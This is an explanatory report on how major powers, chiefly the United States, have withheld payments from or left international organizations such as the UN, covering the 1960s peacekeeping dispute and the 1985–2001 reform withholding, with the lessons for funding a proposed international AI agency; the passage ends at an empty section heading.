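# When Major Powers Withhold Money from International Organizations or Leave Them, and What It Means for an AI Agency

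## How states pay international organizations and how they stop

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to do a shared job, such as inspecting nuclear sites or tracking epidemics. It cannot levy taxes and gets most of its money from member governments, usually with a handful supplying the bulk of it. When one of those few pays late, pays less than it owes or leaves, the organization has to find the money elsewhere or do less. This has happened repeatedly since the 1960s, most often with the United States. An international AI agency, which researchers and some officials have proposed, would probably raise its money the same way.

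### Two kinds of money

An assessed contribution is the share of an organization's budget that its rules require a member to pay each year. Article 17 of the UN Charter, the United Nations' founding treaty, requires members to bear the organization's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly", as quoted in the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the Assembly, which revises the scale of shares every three years. The shares are based broadly on capacity to pay, with a minimum of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%.

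The UN's regular budget for 2026, which covers its core running costs, is $3.45 billion. The United States owes 22% of it, or $759 million, and the poorest members owe $34,504 each. Peacekeeping has a separate scale that charges the five permanent members of the Security Council more, and the US rate there is just over 26%. The two US bills total about $2.2 billion. These figures come from *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer 2026), congressional testimony by Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Schaefer wants the United States to use its money more forcefully as a bargaining tool.

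The specialized agencies, legally separate bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), set their own scales. Only some copy the UN's, so a state can be a minor contributor to one agency and the main funder of another. Browne (2006), in *United Nations System Funding*, put the US share that year at 3.44% for the International Maritime Organization and almost 26% for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

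A voluntary contribution is money a state can stop giving without breaking an obligation. The World Food Programme, which feeds people in emergencies, depends on these contributions. In 2024 the United States gave it over $1.5 billion, more than half of what it received from governments.

The United States supplied 30.5% of government contributions to the whole UN system in 2024, or $14.3 billion, three times as much as Germany, the second-largest contributor. Of that, $3.2 billion was assessed and about $11 billion was voluntary, so the United States could have stopped paying more than three-quarters of its contribution without breaking any law. By contrast, Schaefer puts China's assessed contributions at $2.2 billion and its voluntary ones at $265 million.

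### From a late payment to an exit

In the United States, Congress appropriates the money, usually as a lump sum for a whole account, and the executive branch then decides how much each organization gets, often with little or no consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). An appropriation therefore allows payment but does not guarantee it. Early in 2026, both houses of Congress had agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, but the UN Secretary-General was still warning of "imminent financial collapse", according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*.

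The table runs from the mildest way of stopping to the strongest.

| Way of stopping | Who decides in the United States | Does it break an obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying late in the year | Congress through the timing of appropriations, the executive through the date of payment | Yes, the duty to pay within 30 days |
| Withholding part of an assessed contribution | Congress by statute, or the executive by holding money back | Yes |
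| Capping payment below the assessed rate | Congress by statute | Yes, for the difference |
| Ending voluntary funds | Either branch | No |
| Rescinding money already appropriated | The President proposes, Congress enacts | Only if assessed contributions then go unpaid |
| Withdrawal | The President, in recent practice | No, if the state serves its notice and pays what it owes |

Late payment is so common that it is rarely treated as a breach. The Secretary-General sends out the bills in January, and only a minority of members pay within the 30 days allowed, according to the Geneva human rights group ISHR. In 2026, 55 states met the 8 February deadline (United Nations, 2026). China paid its $641 million on 1 September, which was earlier than in the previous two years. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) records that China finished paying on 29 October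 in 2025 and on 27 December in 2024. When China pays on 27 December, it has met its bill for the year, but the UN has by then covered nearly twelve months of salaries without a fifth of its income.

The United States pays late for a more mechanical reason, its budget schedule. The UN's budget year starts in January and the US fiscal year in October. *U.S. Funding to the United Nations System* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that since the 1980s the State Department has paid nearly all US assessed contributions out of the following fiscal year's money. The UN counts whatever a state still owes on 1 January as arrears, whether the state withheld it on purpose or is just slow to pay.

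Withholding means deliberately not paying all or part of an assessed contribution while remaining a member. From 1980 Congress barred payment of the US share of particular UN programmes it disliked, including a unit on Palestinian rights. The US calculates its share of the programme's cost and deducts that amount from its payment to the UN. This has little effect on the programme, because the UN can usually fund it, at least for a while, from surplus money in the same budget. The Congressional Research Service calls such deductions largely symbolic. Individual members of the appropriations committees can also place a "hold", a request that the State Department not release a payment. Holds have no basis in law, but the executive generally respects them.

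The executive can go much further on its own. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has made only small payments towards its assessed contributions since January 2025. This withholding falls in the same legal category as the Palestinian deductions, but its effect on the payroll is far larger.

A state can withhold money every year by capping its payments in law. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has limited US payments to 25% of the UN peacekeeping budget. The US is charged 26.14%, so on a budget of $5.39 billion the cap leaves about $61 million a year unpaid, which the UN still counts as debt.

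A state that stops making voluntary contributions does not build up a debt. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* describes how the second Trump administration ended all funding for the UN Population Fund, which works on reproductive health. A law from the 1980s lets the President cut off funding to any organization that the President judges to support coercive abortion. The executive may allocate nothing to other bodies.

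Rescission cancels money that Congress has already appropriated. In May 2025 President Trump proposed $7.9 billion of cancellations, only some of them for the UN. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) gives the amounts Congress cancelled that July from the three accounts that matter here:

- $201.8 million from the account for assessed contributions to international organizations
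- $361.2 million from the peacekeeping account
- $436.9 million from the main account for voluntary contributions, which emptied it

The total is almost exactly $1 billion. Cancelling the first two sums did not reduce what the United States owed, and cancelling the third broke no enforceable promise.

Withdrawal formally ends a state's membership. It is the only step in the table that reduces a state's future assessed contributions, since the others either leave the state owing the money or concern money it never owed. In January 2026 the White House announced that the US would withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them UN entities.

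### Notice periods

A state usually cannot leave an international organization as soon as it announces its withdrawal. It must first wait out a notice period, which the founding treaty usually sets. The notice period for the WHO is one year. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in December 2026, about seventeen months later. Some treaties, including the UN Charter, have no exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

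A state that has given notice normally owes contributions throughout the notice period, because membership creates the debt and the state is still a member. The organization has also adopted a budget and hired staff based on a scale of contributions that includes the departing state. The state's payments help cover those commitments while the remaining members agree on reapportionment, which means dividing its share among themselves, or on a smaller budget.

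Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves an organization still owes the debts it incurred before leaving. But international organizations cannot collect these debts by force, and their usual penalty, loss of the vote, does not deter a government that is giving up its seat.

### What the organization can do

The first defence is a reserve, money an organization holds to cover late or missing contributions. The UN's main one is the Working Capital Fund, which members themselves pay into. In 2024 the UN took $250 million from it to meet the September payroll. It then took $226.9 million from a second reserve in October and $130 million from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals in November, the UN's controller said in remarks the United Nations published. Set against the 2026 budget, $250 million is about 26 days of spending, or a third of what the United States owes for the year.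 A reserve of that size can bridge a late payment. It cannot replace a payer, because nobody refills it if the money never comes. (The UN's own rules made matters worse by obliging it to return unspent budget to members even when they had never paid it in, until the Assembly changed the rule in June 2026, as UN News (2026) reported.)

Outside loans would give the UN Secretariat more time when member states don't pay, but it has had to borrow from its own funds. The International Peace Institute's *Resolving the UN's Financial Crisis* (2020) listed commercial loans among the options for member states to consider, along with letting the Secretariat pool cash from its separate budgets. The General Assembly has since allowed peacekeeping missions that are still active to pool their cash and draw on a dedicated reserve. According to a United Nations account of a budget committee meeting, these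 measures were not enough, and the missions began cutting their spending by 15%.

### Loss of the vote

The UN's one formal sanction for non-payment is Article 19 of the Charter. A member "shall have no vote in the General Assembly" if its arrears equal or exceed "the amount of the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years". The Assembly may still let it vote if satisfied that the failure to pay is due to conditions beyond the member's control. Arrears include unpaid peacekeeping bills as well as unpaid contributions to the regular budget. Soviet and French refusals to pay for peacekeeping first tested this rule in the 1960s.

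A state that starts with no debt and owes the same amount every year reaches the Article 19 threshold after two years if it pays nothing, four years if it pays half, and forty years if it withholds 5%. The American peacekeeping cap alone, which withholds $61 million a year from total bills of $2.2 billion, would take about seventy-two years to reach it. A state that pays in full every December never does. Article 19 therefore affects only members that stop paying almost entirely, and most of the ways of stopping in the table fall outside it.

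The United States is now close to losing its vote at the UN. The threshold is two years of bills, or about $4.4 billion at the 2026 level. On 30 April 2026 the United States had $2.04 billion unpaid for the regular budget and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping, or $4.28 billion in all, according to the Congressional Research Service. The unpaid bills of 2026 become arrears on 1 January 2027. Eugene Chen, writing as casquebleu (2025), forecast in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* that the debt could pass $5.3 billion by then and that Washington might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote. It paid about $160 million in February 2026, and in July the State Department reportedly told Congress that it intended to pay $725 million more. Together these payments would total $885 million, close enough to Chen's rough figure to leave the vote in doubt.

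A state that has lost its vote can recover it by paying enough to bring its debt below the threshold, without clearing the whole debt. In 2021 Iran had to pay at least $16.3 million, as Africanews (2021) reported. Venezuela had no vote in January 2026 and owed $38 million in arrears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Assembly also grants exemptions. A United Nations resolution let Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe keep voting until the end of the 2025–26 session. Schaefer thinks the Assembly is unlikely to find that the United States' failure to pay was beyond its control, and that seems right.

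Other organizations have similar clauses, including the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The penalty is weakest against the members whose money matters most. Article 19 does not apply to the Security Council, so the United States would keep its vote and veto there, and casquebleu expects it to accept losing its General Assembly vote before the end of the Trump term.

### Leverage and refusal

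Governments stop paying for two reasons. The first is to make the organization change. In April 2026 the US administration reportedly circulated a paper offering to pay a "significant" part of its debt that year if the UN changed its pensions and cut senior posts. Schaefer argues that this kind of pressure works better than any other, and credits it with a $270 million cut in the UN's regular budget. The cut did happen, but whether it justified withholding the money is more disputed. Some in Congress hold that withholding weakens the American voice in the negotiations it is meant to influence.

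Other governments want no part in an organization's work at all, and the same government may want to reform one body and leave another. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, made this distinction in testimony in March 2026, when he promised to work with the UN leadership on reform but to leave agencies that "undermine our sovereignty and cannot be reformed". An organization can bargain with a government that wants reform, but concessions gain it nothing from one that wants no part in its work, and its managers would do better to spend the notice period finding other money.

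An organization struggles to tell in time whether a state is withholding money to force changes or preparing to leave, because both begin with a missed payment. Even Schaefer, who supports this kind of pressure, complains that a US review of memberships ran for more than a year despite a 180-day deadline, and that the US gave no reason for most of the exits that followed. In April 2026, many large recipients of American money still did not know whether they could keep it by meeting US demands or needed to find another funder.

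## Soviet and French refusal to pay for UN peacekeeping, 1960–1965

The Soviet Union and France were the first major powers to refuse to pay assessed contributions, in both cases for UN peacekeeping. In November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis, the General Assembly sent a UN force to supervise the ceasefire. In July 1960 the Security Council sent a much larger force to the Congo, which had just become independent from Belgium and was falling apart. The Assembly kept the costs of both forces in special accounts outside the regular budget but divided most of them among all the members, as it did the UN's ordinary costs.

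The Suez force cost about $20 million a year. The Assembly appropriated $100 million for the Congo operation for the first ten months of 1961, well above the UN's regular budget for a full year.

### Why Moscow and Paris would not pay

The Soviet Union held that the countries that had attacked Egypt should pay for the Suez force. Some other governments took the same view, according to *Background & History*, an account of UN finances by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored them.

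The quarrel over the Congo was more bitter. The Soviet Union had expected the UN force to help the Congo's prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and after his overthrow and murder it concluded that the force was working for the West. France had paid its share of the Suez force's costs, but it disliked the Congo operation and objected on principle to the Assembly using its control of the budget to make states pay for operations they had not agreed to.

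Neither government could easily say that it had opposed the Congo force from the start. On 22 July 1960 both joined a unanimous Security Council vote to commend the Secretary-General for how he was carrying out the operation.

### The case in The Hague

In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, for a non-binding advisory opinion. The question was whether the money authorized for the two forces counted as "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter requires all members to share. France proposed an amendment asking the judges to decide first whether the Assembly had approved the spending in conformity with the Charter, but the Assembly voted it down. The court answered yes to the Assembly's question, by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, delivered on 20 July 1962.

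The states that objected to paying had argued that "expenses" meant only the UN's ordinary administrative costs. The judges pointed out that another paragraph of Article 17 mentions the "administrative budgets" of the specialized agencies, so the drafters knew the word "administrative" and had left it out of the rule for the UN itself. The Assembly had also provided for unforeseen spending on peace and security every year since 1947, usually without a dissenting vote.

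A stronger argument was that only the Security Council could charge members for peacekeeping. The Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, while the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, which the objectors said cannot create a debt. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council but not in the Assembly, so under this reading it could block any charge to itself. The judges replied that "primary" did not mean exclusive. Only the Council can order coercion against a state, they said, but neither force was there to coerce one. They also held that the power to divide up expenses belongs to the Assembly, even when the Council has started the operation.

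The objectors also relied on Article 43, under which states were to agree with the Security Council on the troops and facilities they would lend it. They argued that those agreements would also settle the costs. No such agreements existed, and the judges thought that, without them, this reading would leave the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation".

The judges then turned to the question France had wanted to put, which was what would follow if the wrong body had authorized the spending. They said that when the UN does something appropriate to one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to have acted within its powers. Even if the wrong body made the decision, the UN might still owe the money, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

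Five judges of the International Court of Justice dissented, including the Soviet judge, Koretsky, the French judge, Basdevant, and the Court's president, Bohdan Winiarski of Poland. Winiarski rejected the argument that an organ acts lawfully just because it is pursuing one of the UN's aims. He argued that the Charter's drafters had carefully divided powers among the organs and, as the veto shows, had preferred a UN that sometimes could not act to one in which an organ could exceed its powers. He added that an Assembly recommendation did not bind a state that rejected it, so it could not oblige that state to pay.

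This objection is serious because, under the majority's presumption, a state outvoted in the Assembly can hardly ever show that a bill is unlawful. The judges also noted that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its organs' decisions are valid.

### A debt nobody could collect

The Assembly accepted the opinion by a large majority in December 1962. The Soviet Union and France still did not pay, and the UN could not make them.

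The ruling meant that unpaid peacekeeping bills counted as arrears under Article 19, which takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' contributions. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than $50 million, which put it over the limit. France owed more than $15 million and was due to cross the limit on 1 January 1965. The dispute was now about whether two permanent members of the Security Council could vote in the Assembly.

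Meanwhile, from 1962, the UN borrowed by issuing $169 million in bonds, enough to run the Congo force for about seventeen months at the 1961 rate. It planned to repay the bonds from the regular budget, so governments that had refused their Congo assessments would be charged for part of the same cost through their regular dues. Some governments calculated that part and deducted it from their payments. Global Policy Forum regards this as the start of targeted withholding from the regular budget, the method the US Congress later applied to programmes it disliked. The UN also delayed reimbursing the countries that had supplied troops and equipment, so these countries, some of them poor, were in effect lending it money.

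Issuing bonds was a reasonable way to deal with a shortage of cash, but it could not settle who would eventually pay, because the money to redeem the bonds had to come from the same members.

### A session without votes

In 1964 the United States was the strictest defender of the duty to pay, holding that a member whose arrears exceeded the limit automatically lost its vote. The Soviet Union replied that the Assembly would first have to decide on the suspension, and that the Congo and Suez bills were not proper contributions in any case. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII* reports that the Johnson administration chose confrontation after talks in the spring failed.

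The United States threatened to cut its payments drastically if the Assembly did not apply Article 19. Time's *United Nations Red Green or Yellow* put those payments at 37% of the UN's operating budget. The Soviet Union replied that being punished would force it to review its "attitude toward the United Nations". Most other members took this as a hint that the Soviet Union might walk out.

The session opened on 1 December 1964, two months late. To get it started, the members agreed to raise only matters they could settle without objection, and the United States put off its demand, as Time's *United Nations in Limbo* reported. Avoiding votes meant that nobody had to rule on whether the Soviet vote counted. It also meant that the Assembly could do very little, and the British representative later called the session a "vast voteless wilderness". The Assembly did not even formally approve its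 delegates' credentials.

American officials began to waver. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official and an American, sent a warning that distressed President Johnson. That February, Ambassador Adlai Stevenson told Johnson by telephone that he would have accepted a Soviet payment, apparently of $15 million, and dropped the point until September "in order to preserve the organization" (Office of the Historian, *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and the Representative to the United Nations*). The State Department had not backed him.

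On 18 February, the last day before the Assembly adjourned, Albania insisted on a vote, and the United States let it go ahead as a matter of procedure. In the United Nations' *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965), Albania's delegate boasted that this had called the American bluff and shown there had never been any reason to fear a clash. But there was no clash because the United States did not challenge anyone's vote, so the episode cannot show how the Soviet Union would have responded to a challenge.

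### The American reservation

That spring McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, considered a bargain with the Soviet Union. If it contributed enough, Washington would promise that the UN would not charge it for future operations it fundamentally opposed. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, he leaned towards backing down if that failed. He wrote that it made little sense to "ruin" the UN over a few million dollars, and that the United States might itself one day want to refuse to pay for peacekeeping.

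By the summer, Canada had withdrawn its support for applying Article 19, and Britain wanted to concede even more than Washington did. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Dean Rusk told the President that the American position would now lose in the Assembly. He advised against a vote because it would probably produce a formal decision to excuse the Soviet Union and France from paying. He preferred to leave the debts on the books, though he doubted that the Assembly would ever collect them, and to announce that the United States would claim the same freedom not to pay. He expected Congress to find this easier to accept.

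Arthur Goldberg, who became ambassador after Stevenson died in July, announced on 16 August 1965 that the United States would stop pressing for Article 19 to be applied. But if other members could make exceptions to the principle that all share the costs, the United States reserved the right to do the same for "strong and compelling" reasons. The American delegation asked for the words "strong and" to be inserted, and they appear in the United Nations' corrected *Summary Record of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1965).

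Rusk told the British ambassador that month that the reservation covered all UN operations, not only peacekeeping, according to *Memorandum of Conversation*, a note by the State Department official Thomas Judd. He gave the example of a costly programme at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development conference, where developing countries had a majority.

The Assembly settled the matter on 1 September, again without a vote. It agreed to return to its normal rules, not to raise Article 19 over the Suez and Congo forces, and to cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions, especially from rich countries.

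It was unclear which rich countries would contribute. At the committee meeting the day before, France said it had made no commitment to contribute, and the Netherlands, which had paid everything it owed, said the appeal should go first to the rich countries in arrears (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Eighteenth Meeting*, 1965). Rusk had already told the British that the United States would probably give nothing. Some governments pledged money, but a year later the UN was still short, and Secretary-General U Thant announced that he would step down. The Office of the Historian describes this as a calculated attempt to get more money from the major powers. He stayed on, and made relief of the UN's finances one of his conditions.

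### Whether the retreat saved the UN

The usual lesson of the dispute is that an organization will not use a penalty that would take away a great power's vote. The record supports this, with some limits. The 1965 settlement covered only two peacekeeping forces and left Article 19 in place. The Assembly has since enforced it against smaller debtors such as Iran and Venezuela, and in 1999 the United States paid enough to keep its vote, so the rule can still get a large member to pay if that member cares about voting and can find the money. In 1964 the rule failed against governments that refused to pay on principle, one of which seemed ready to leave, because it needed the other members' support and most would not give it.

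Stevenson and Bunche would have said that this was no failure, because in their view the Assembly gave up a penalty to keep a member that mattered more. Soviet and French debts totaled around $70 million, roughly seven months of spending on the Congo operation. Without the Soviet Union, the UN would have been in effect a Western alliance, and a Soviet departure might have taken much of Eastern Europe with it. Nobody can show that Moscow would have left, since its threat to review its "attitude" committed it to nothing. But the members could not test the threat without risking that departure, and it seems right that they did not try.

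Bundy had wanted the Soviet Union to pay in exchange for an exemption from future bills. In the end it got much the same freedom in practice without paying, and the United States reserved that freedom for itself as well. The US reservation did not reduce the UN's income at first, because the United States was then paying its assessments. It mattered once Congress found UN programmes it did not want to fund. By then the United States, which had argued hardest for a binding duty to pay, had already put its own exception on record.

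## US withholding from the UN for reform, 1985–2001

From the mid-1970s the United States regularly voted against the UN's budget and lost, but still paid nearly all of its share. At the end of 1984 it owed the regular budget only $11.5 million. Congress then began to make payment depend on how the UN decided its budget, and by the end of 1989 the debt had reached $365 million, according to *U.N. Regular Budget Funding* (Bite 1995), a report written for Congress.

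Congress complained that the states that set the budget did not pay for it. A two-thirds majority of the members can adopt a budget, however little they pay. *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* (1986), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, pointed out that fifteen of the 159 members paid close to 80% of the budget. Eighty others, a majority of the Assembly, together paid less than 1% and so had little reason to keep spending down.

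The paper also put the budget's growth between 1972 and 1982 at over 700%, from about $220 million to $1.5 billion. This figure is exaggerated because it compares a one-year budget with a two-year one, which the UN switched to in 1974. Annual spending roughly tripled, during a decade of high inflation.

### The Kassebaum–Solomon amendment

Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Congressman Gerald Solomon, both Republicans, added an amendment to the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1986 and 1987*, which became law in August 1985. The UN and its main agencies were then charging the United States about 25% of their budgets. From fiscal year 1987, the amendment barred the government from paying more than 20% of any of these organizations' budgets until that organization gave its members votes on budget matters "proportionate to the contribution" each one made.

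Going from 25% to 20% took away a fifth of the American payment, or $79 million in the first year.

Read literally, the amendment required a change to Article 18 of the UN Charter, which gives each member one vote. The states that would have lost influence had more than enough votes to block the change. American officials soon hinted that they would accept less. Allan Gerson, a deputy assistant attorney general, said in June 1986 that the wording left "a lot to be negotiated". The Heritage Foundation suggested that Congress might accept a budget committee that worked by consensus, approving only what no member opposed.

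### Consensus instead of weighted votes

In December 1985, the General Assembly appointed eighteen government experts to review how the UN managed its money. It adopted most of their recommendations in resolution 41/213 on 19 December 1986. *Selected Resolutions Concerning the Review of the Efficiency* (1987), a collection from the UN's commission for Latin America (ECLAC), includes the resolution's text.

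Under the new procedure, the Secretary-General presents an outline a year before each two-year budget, with the expected total, the priorities and the rate of growth. A planning committee of some member states examines the outline and decides by consensus. It then goes to the Fifth Committee, the budget committee on which every member state sits, which should make "all possible efforts" to reach "the broadest possible agreement" before sending anything to the full Assembly. If members want a new programme after the Secretary-General has proposed the budget, they must pay for it from a small contingency fund, cut something else or wait.

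The resolution doesn't explicitly require the Fifth Committee to reach consensus. According to a legal history published by the United Nations, "broadest possible agreement" meant consensus, but the drafters needed the vaguer phrase to get the UN's lawyers to approve it. The lawyers found that it left Article 18 of the Charter unchanged. Global Policy Forum thinks the resolution violated the Charter anyway, but the lawyers' argument is stronger because any member can still call a vote and the majority still decides the outcome.

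In one respect, the United States got more than it had asked for. Consensus lets a single large payer hold up a budget, whereas the quarter of the votes that Washington had sought could not have blocked one that needed only a two-thirds majority. But every other member can also hold up a budget, and the majority can outvote an objector whenever it chooses. Bite calls the arrangement "a very fragile instrument". It held partly because a contested vote might have led Washington to bring back the 20% cut.

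The Assembly quickly became less divided over the budget. In December 1985 it approved the final budget for 1984–1985 by 125 votes to 12, with 10 abstentions. In December 1987 it passed the next two-year budget by 146 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions and every major contributor in favour. A year later it approved the revised budget and the first budget outline without a vote.

The procedure also gave the major contributors control over budget growth. In 1993 the Secretary-General proposed a budget of $2.749 billion, an increase of 1% after inflation, citing a sixfold rise in peacekeeping. The major contributors refused to consider it, and the Assembly settled on $2.58 billion. The Clinton administration still withheld 20% of its next contribution until it could see how the following budget was developing, using a 1994 version of the amendment that left the cut to the President's discretion.

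### Most of the missing money had nothing to do with reform

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, added up unpaid US contributions to the UN and seven related agencies, including the WHO and the IAEA. GAO's *Issues Related to Payment of U.S. Contributions* (1989) found that the total had grown from about $9 million through fiscal year 1985 to $440 million through fiscal year 1989, including $279 million owed to the UN itself. The $440 million was almost as much as the eight organizations charged the United States for all of 1988.

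| Reason for the cut | Amount withheld by 1989 |
|---|---|
| Congress appropriated less than the bills, largely to limit the US deficit | about $300 million |
| Pressure for reform, including $79 million under Kassebaum–Solomon | about $125 million |
| Objections to particular programmes | about $16 million |

The deficit cuts came from American budget politics. In 1986 the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required cuts across the government when the deficit passed a ceiling, reduced US funding for the eight organizations by $18 million. A budget deal in late 1987 then limited the State Department's next request to a 2% increase, while the falling dollar was raising the dollar cost of US dues. This contributed to a gap of about $140 million in one year.

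The reform money included about $38 million from a dispute over how much the organizations should charge to reimburse their staff for American income tax. The programme cuts, which Congress had begun in 1980, targeted activities that helped the Palestine Liberation Organization and SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement.

An organization that met every American condition would therefore still not have received most of the money. A more popular UN might have received more in the same budget deals, but nothing guaranteed that.

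Late payment made things worse. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1983, the United States switched from quarterly instalments to its present practice of paying late in the year from the next fiscal year's appropriation. This let it skip one year's payment to the UN's regular budget, a one-time saving. The organizations then had to wait every autumn for Congress to appropriate the money. In 1987 the President signed the appropriation into law on 22 December, nine days before the UN's year ended. In 1986 the WHO received $10 million of the $63 million it had billed the United States.

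By the end of 1987 the eight organizations had also lost an estimated $292 million to exchange rate changes, and other members owed them $194 million. Yet UN officials told GAO that their most serious problem was not knowing how much the United States would pay or when.

### How the organizations coped

The eight organizations froze hiring and promotions, and cancelled or postponed meetings, travel, publications and equipment purchases. They reported that this saved about $220 million in 1986 and 1987. They also spent about $350 million of their reserves and kept about $53 million of old surpluses that they would normally have credited to members. Nearly two-thirds of this total therefore came from money they already held. Members would have to refill the reserves through later assessments, and the United States would owe about a quarter of those.

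The UN finished 1987 with a surplus on paper, which its rules would normally have required it to return to members. The Secretary-General reported that the savings were "more illusory than real" because the UN had no cash to give back, and the General Assembly suspended that rule for that budget.

American officials could not name a programme of special interest to the United States that the shortage had ended, but they said that work had slowed overall and that managers and governing bodies had spent much of their time on the crisis. Global Policy Forum writes that the UN had to lay off many staff, but GAO found that the organizations had saved on personnel by leaving posts empty. The officials thought the savings were mostly a short-term reaction, with little rethinking of how the agencies worked.

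GAO also cautioned that repaying the money might simply make the organizations grow. They had either dropped the activities it was meant for or put them into later budgets, so in principle they no longer needed it. This reasoning makes withholding hard to reverse, because an organization that gets through a year without the money appears not to need it. The State Department still planned to repay the money over six years. Its assistant secretary for international organizations, John Bolton, told GAO that most of the agencies would at first use the payments to rebuild their reserves.

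According to Global Policy Forum, American diplomats promised in 1986 to clear the debt if the UN adopted consensus budgeting. The UN adopted it, but the debt kept rising for three years. The first Bush administration then paid part of it, reducing the amount owed to the regular budget to $240 million by the end of 1992.

### The peacekeeping cap and the vote

The next dispute was over the US share of peacekeeping costs. The UN started more than twenty operations between 1988 and 1994, and annual spending on them rose from $384 million to over $4 billion (Schaefer 2022, *Time for a New Helms–Biden Agreement to Reform the U.N.*). The US share was about 31%. In 1993 President Clinton asked the General Assembly to lower it, but other members refused.

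In the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1994 and 1995* (1994), Congress then capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25% from fiscal year 1996. The UN kept charging the higher rate, so every $1 billion it spent on peacekeeping added about $60 million to the US debt to the UN. The cap could be satisfied only if other governments agreed to pay more, whereas Kassebaum–Solomon had left room for a settlement over procedure.

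By 1999 the United States was close to losing its General Assembly vote under Article 19. GAO's *Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears* (1999) projected that it would owe $1,435 million on 1 January 2000, against a limit of $1,282 million. To keep its vote, it needed to pay about $153 million on top of the $508 million that the State Department already expected to pay that year. The debt had hardly changed since 1996. The United States was in danger largely because the limit had fallen, as the UN spent less on peacekeeping and so charged it less.

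The United States owed the UN $1,294 million at the start of 1999 and refused outright to pay $472 million of it on grounds of law or policy. The threat that it would lose its General Assembly vote was credible, because thirty smaller debtors had no vote that May. According to Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation*, the United States kept its vote by paying $51 million on 21 December.

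### The Helms–Biden agreement

By then Congress had agreed to a larger settlement. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a long-standing critic of the UN, had negotiated it in 1997 with Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, and the Clinton administration. It offered $926 million towards a debt that the UN put at about $1.5 billion. Of this, $819 million was cash for the UN and other international organizations. The United States would write off the other $107 million, which the UN owed it for help with peacekeeping.

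The Senate had passed the plan by 90 votes to 5 in June 1997, as part of a larger bill, after rejecting a proposal to pay the same $819 million without conditions. The plan then stalled for more than two years because House Republicans would release the money only with a ban on funding foreign family planning groups that promoted abortion rights. Clinton threatened a veto, then accepted a version of the ban in November 1999, weeks before the US was due to lose its vote in the UN General Assembly.

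*U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform* (Bite, Browne and McHugh, 1998) sets out the three payments and their conditions as they stood in the 1998 bill.

| Payment | Main conditions in the 1998 bill |
|---|---|
| $100 million | The UN does not tax Americans, create a standing army, control American parks, charge interest on US arrears or borrow from outside |
| $475 million | The US share falls from 25% to 22% of the regular budgets of the UN, WHO, ILO and FAO, and from 31% to 25% of peacekeeping; the UN moves disputed old debts to a separate account that does not count under Article 19 |
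| $244 million | The US share falls to 20%; the WHO, ILO and FAO appoint inspectors general and cut their budgets; the UN adopts merit hiring and a staff code of conduct and gives the US a seat on its budget advisory committee |

The ILO deals with labour standards and the FAO with food and agriculture. The 1999 law kept the three payments but softened the hardest demands. The American share had to fall only to 22%, and the three agencies had to freeze their budgets in cash terms instead of cutting them.

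The conditions for the first payment appeared to require no change from the UN, which was doing none of the things they prohibited. Biden told the Senate that the danger to American sovereignty was "basically zero". But two of the conditions were useful to a country that expected to withhold money again. One barred the UN from charging interest, which would have made late payment expensive. The other barred it from taking outside loans, which would have helped it keep going without American money.

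The main difficulty was getting other members to accept a lower US share. In December 1997 the General Assembly kept the share at 25% but allowed for reconsidering it if the United States reduced its arrears. Other industrial countries were already paying more because of the ceiling on the US share, and Japan's share was about to pass 20%. In November 1999 Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, began a campaign to persuade them to accept the reduction. By January 2001 the members had accepted a 22% ceiling for the regular budget and a new formula for peacekeeping, which Holbrooke expected to lower the US peacekeeping share gradually to 25%.

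The US government treated this as enough. The Congressional Research Service (2003) counted $712 million credited against US debts to the UN and its peacekeeping operations, with the remaining $214 million set aside for other organizations.

The UN did not meet two of the conditions. It never created the separate account, and in 2022 it still counted more than $250 million of peacekeeping debt from the 1990s that the United States did not recognize. The American peacekeeping rate fell below 26% in 2008 and 2009, then rose to 28.57% in 2016.

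### The case for withholding

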